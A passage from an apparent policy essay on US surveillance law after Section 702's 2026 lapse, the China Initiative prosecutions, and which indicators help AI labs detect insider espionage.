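| Individual orders under the same act | Surveillance of a suspected foreign agent inside the United States | A judge must find probable cause | In force |
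| Executive Order 12333 | Spying mainly abroad, including access to foreign computers | Attorney general's rules on information about US persons | In force, with no expiry date |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Sharing technical threat data among companies and with the government | Companies must remove unrelated personal information | Last extended, early in 2026, to 30 September |

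Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over foreigners' communications. The government does not need a warrant for each target. Officials instead submit to a special court the categories of intelligence they want (Holland & Knight, a law firm, 2026). The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected this way (Michigan Public, 2026).

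Suppose an officer in Nanjing uses an American email service to write to an engineer at an AI lab in California. The NSA may target the officer under Section 702 and will collect the engineer's replies in the process. It may not target the engineer, even if the engineer is a foreign national, and it may not target the officer as a pretext for reading the engineer's email. If the replies suggest that the engineer is working for the officer, the FBI can ask a judge for an individual order.

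Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection had not stopped six months later. It continues because the court approved a year's certifications on 17 March, and these remain valid until they expire, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. In 2008 Yahoo refused to obey an order during a similar gap, and the court ruled against it. Before the 2026 lapse, Senator Chuck Grassley warned that lawsuits might stop collection, News From The States reports.

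In November 2026 the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. By 18 November congressional leaders had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a community news site. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter in which that group and 26 others opposed renewing the law through that bill. The groups expect the next Congress to be more willing to add privacy protections.

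The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American's name. The FBI has misused such searches, and Congress tightened the rules in 2024. Agents now need prior approval from a supervisor who is not a political appointee, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), a partisan collection of arguments for renewal.

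Requiring the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' data could affect warnings to AI labs, because the FBI also searches for the names of possible victims. In the year to November 2021 it made up to 3.4 million such searches, and more than half of them concerned one set of foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure. An agent who wants to know whether spies have discussed an AI lab has no probable cause to suspect the lab, and so could not get an ordinary warrant. But a warrant amendment that failed on a tied House vote in April 2024 had exceptions for people who consent and for known malware. With such exceptions, a warrant rule need not stop the FBI from warning a lab, because the lab could consent in advance to searches for its own name.

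Section 702 can also help vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* notes that the section allowed searches for this purpose. Such a search might reveal a foreign engineer's undisclosed link to an intelligence service before the engineer arrived at a lab. It would not help with a citizen whom a foreign service had recruited.

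Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most spying done abroad without an American company's help. The NSA probably relied on it when it broke into the computers of BYZANTINE CANDOR. The lapse of Section 702 does not affect the order, and the Senate's intelligence bill refers to it as a current authority. An agency that lost access to American email services could therefore keep watching a hacking unit's own network, though that is much harder.

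The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a control server, and from antitrust claims when they share these signs with competitors. The law expired in September 2025 and Congress has revived it only for short periods, so a company should check that the protections are in force before relying on them. Even when in force, the law would cover a malicious file sent to an engineer much more clearly than a rumour that the engineer had met a foreign official, because it was written for technical data.

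### The China Initiative and its results

The China Initiative provides the clearest record of what happens when investigators act on weak indicators about people. The Justice Department started it in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of its cases came to concern university researchers who had not disclosed Chinese grants or jobs.

The department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so MIT Technology Review compiled its own list in December 2021. It found 77 cases with 148 defendants, about 88% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Forty defendants (27%) had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Many of the others were in China, where American courts couldn't reach them, so the low conviction rate does not mean that the remaining 73% were innocent.

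Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic in the programme to stand trial. An FBI agent became interested in him in 2018 after a web search and an automatic translation suggested a link to a Chinese talent programme. Agents followed Hu and his son for nearly two years and found no evidence of spying. Prosecutors instead charged Hu with hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which funded some of his research. At the trial, the agent admitted having falsely told the University of Tennessee that Hu was connected with the Chinese military.

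The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu of all charges. The judge found no evidence that Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. By then Hu had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. The university later gave him the job back.

In an earlier case, prosecutors misidentified the technology. In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a US citizen and physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia. Prosecutors accused him of sending Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", which is used to make superconducting films and which he had agreed not to share. The emails described a different device. Prosecutors dropped the charges that September after other physicists, including an inventor of the pocket heater, explained the mistake. Xi then sued, alleging among other things that the government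 had searched his communications without a warrant.

The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the review, concluded that the name and the grouping of cases had created a harmful perception of bias. But he said he had found no evidence that prosecutors had acted out of prejudice, and insisted that the threat from China was real.

Defenders of the China Initiative can also point to its successes, including the convictions of Xu Yanjun, for trying to steal GE's engine technology, and Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, for lying about his ties to a Chinese talent programme. Chinese intelligence officers do often approach people with family or professional links to China, so investigators who ignored such links would miss some real attempts. This is a good reason to offer those people protection and an easy way to report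 an approach, but a much weaker reason to suspect them.

### Which indicators failed

The indicators that failed in these cases were common among innocent researchers. Chinese universities had invited thousands of foreign-based scientists to give talks, supervise students or take part-time posts, and their American employers often encouraged this. Disclosure rules were also confusing. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the Chinese ties they had accused him of hiding.

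Foreign ties are a poor indicator of spying inside an AI lab, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 300 engineers at a lab come from abroad and a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of them. If 90% of recruited engineers and 60% of the others have a professional contact close to their home government, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. About 180 of the engineers would have such a contact, and each of them would have about a 0.5% chance of being the spy.

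How people use their access is usually more informative. Suppose that half of recruited engineers try to list weight files they don't need for their work, but only 1 in 200 of the others do. Recruited engineers are then 100 times as likely to do this, and an engineer who does it has about a 25% chance of being the spy. That is enough to suspend access and ask questions, though three out of four people flagged would be innocent. The test applies equally to an engineer born in Ohio, whom the search for foreign ties would not have considered.

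The Xi case shows that investigators who don't understand the technology can misread even a person's behaviour. An agent who found an engineer emailing code to a colleague abroad might not know whether the code contained a trade secret or implemented a published method. Someone who works on similar systems should check the code before anyone makes an accusation.

Feith wants labs to watch for misuse of access and unusual activity, but also for "undisclosed affiliations", the indicator that failed in the cases of Hu and Chen. That indicator would be more useful if labs first told staff exactly which affiliations to disclose and made it safe to disclose them, because hiding an affiliation after a clear request is better grounds for suspicion than leaving it off a confusing form.

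Mistaken suspicion also makes people less willing to help. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and 72% did not feel safe as researchers there. The respondents chose whether to answer, so the true share may be lower. AI labs depend on researchers like these to report suspicious approaches. In the earlier hypothetical example, if fear of becoming a suspect cut each employee's chance of reporting an approach from 30% to 10%, the lab's chance of hearing about a plot with five approaches would fall from 83% to 41%.
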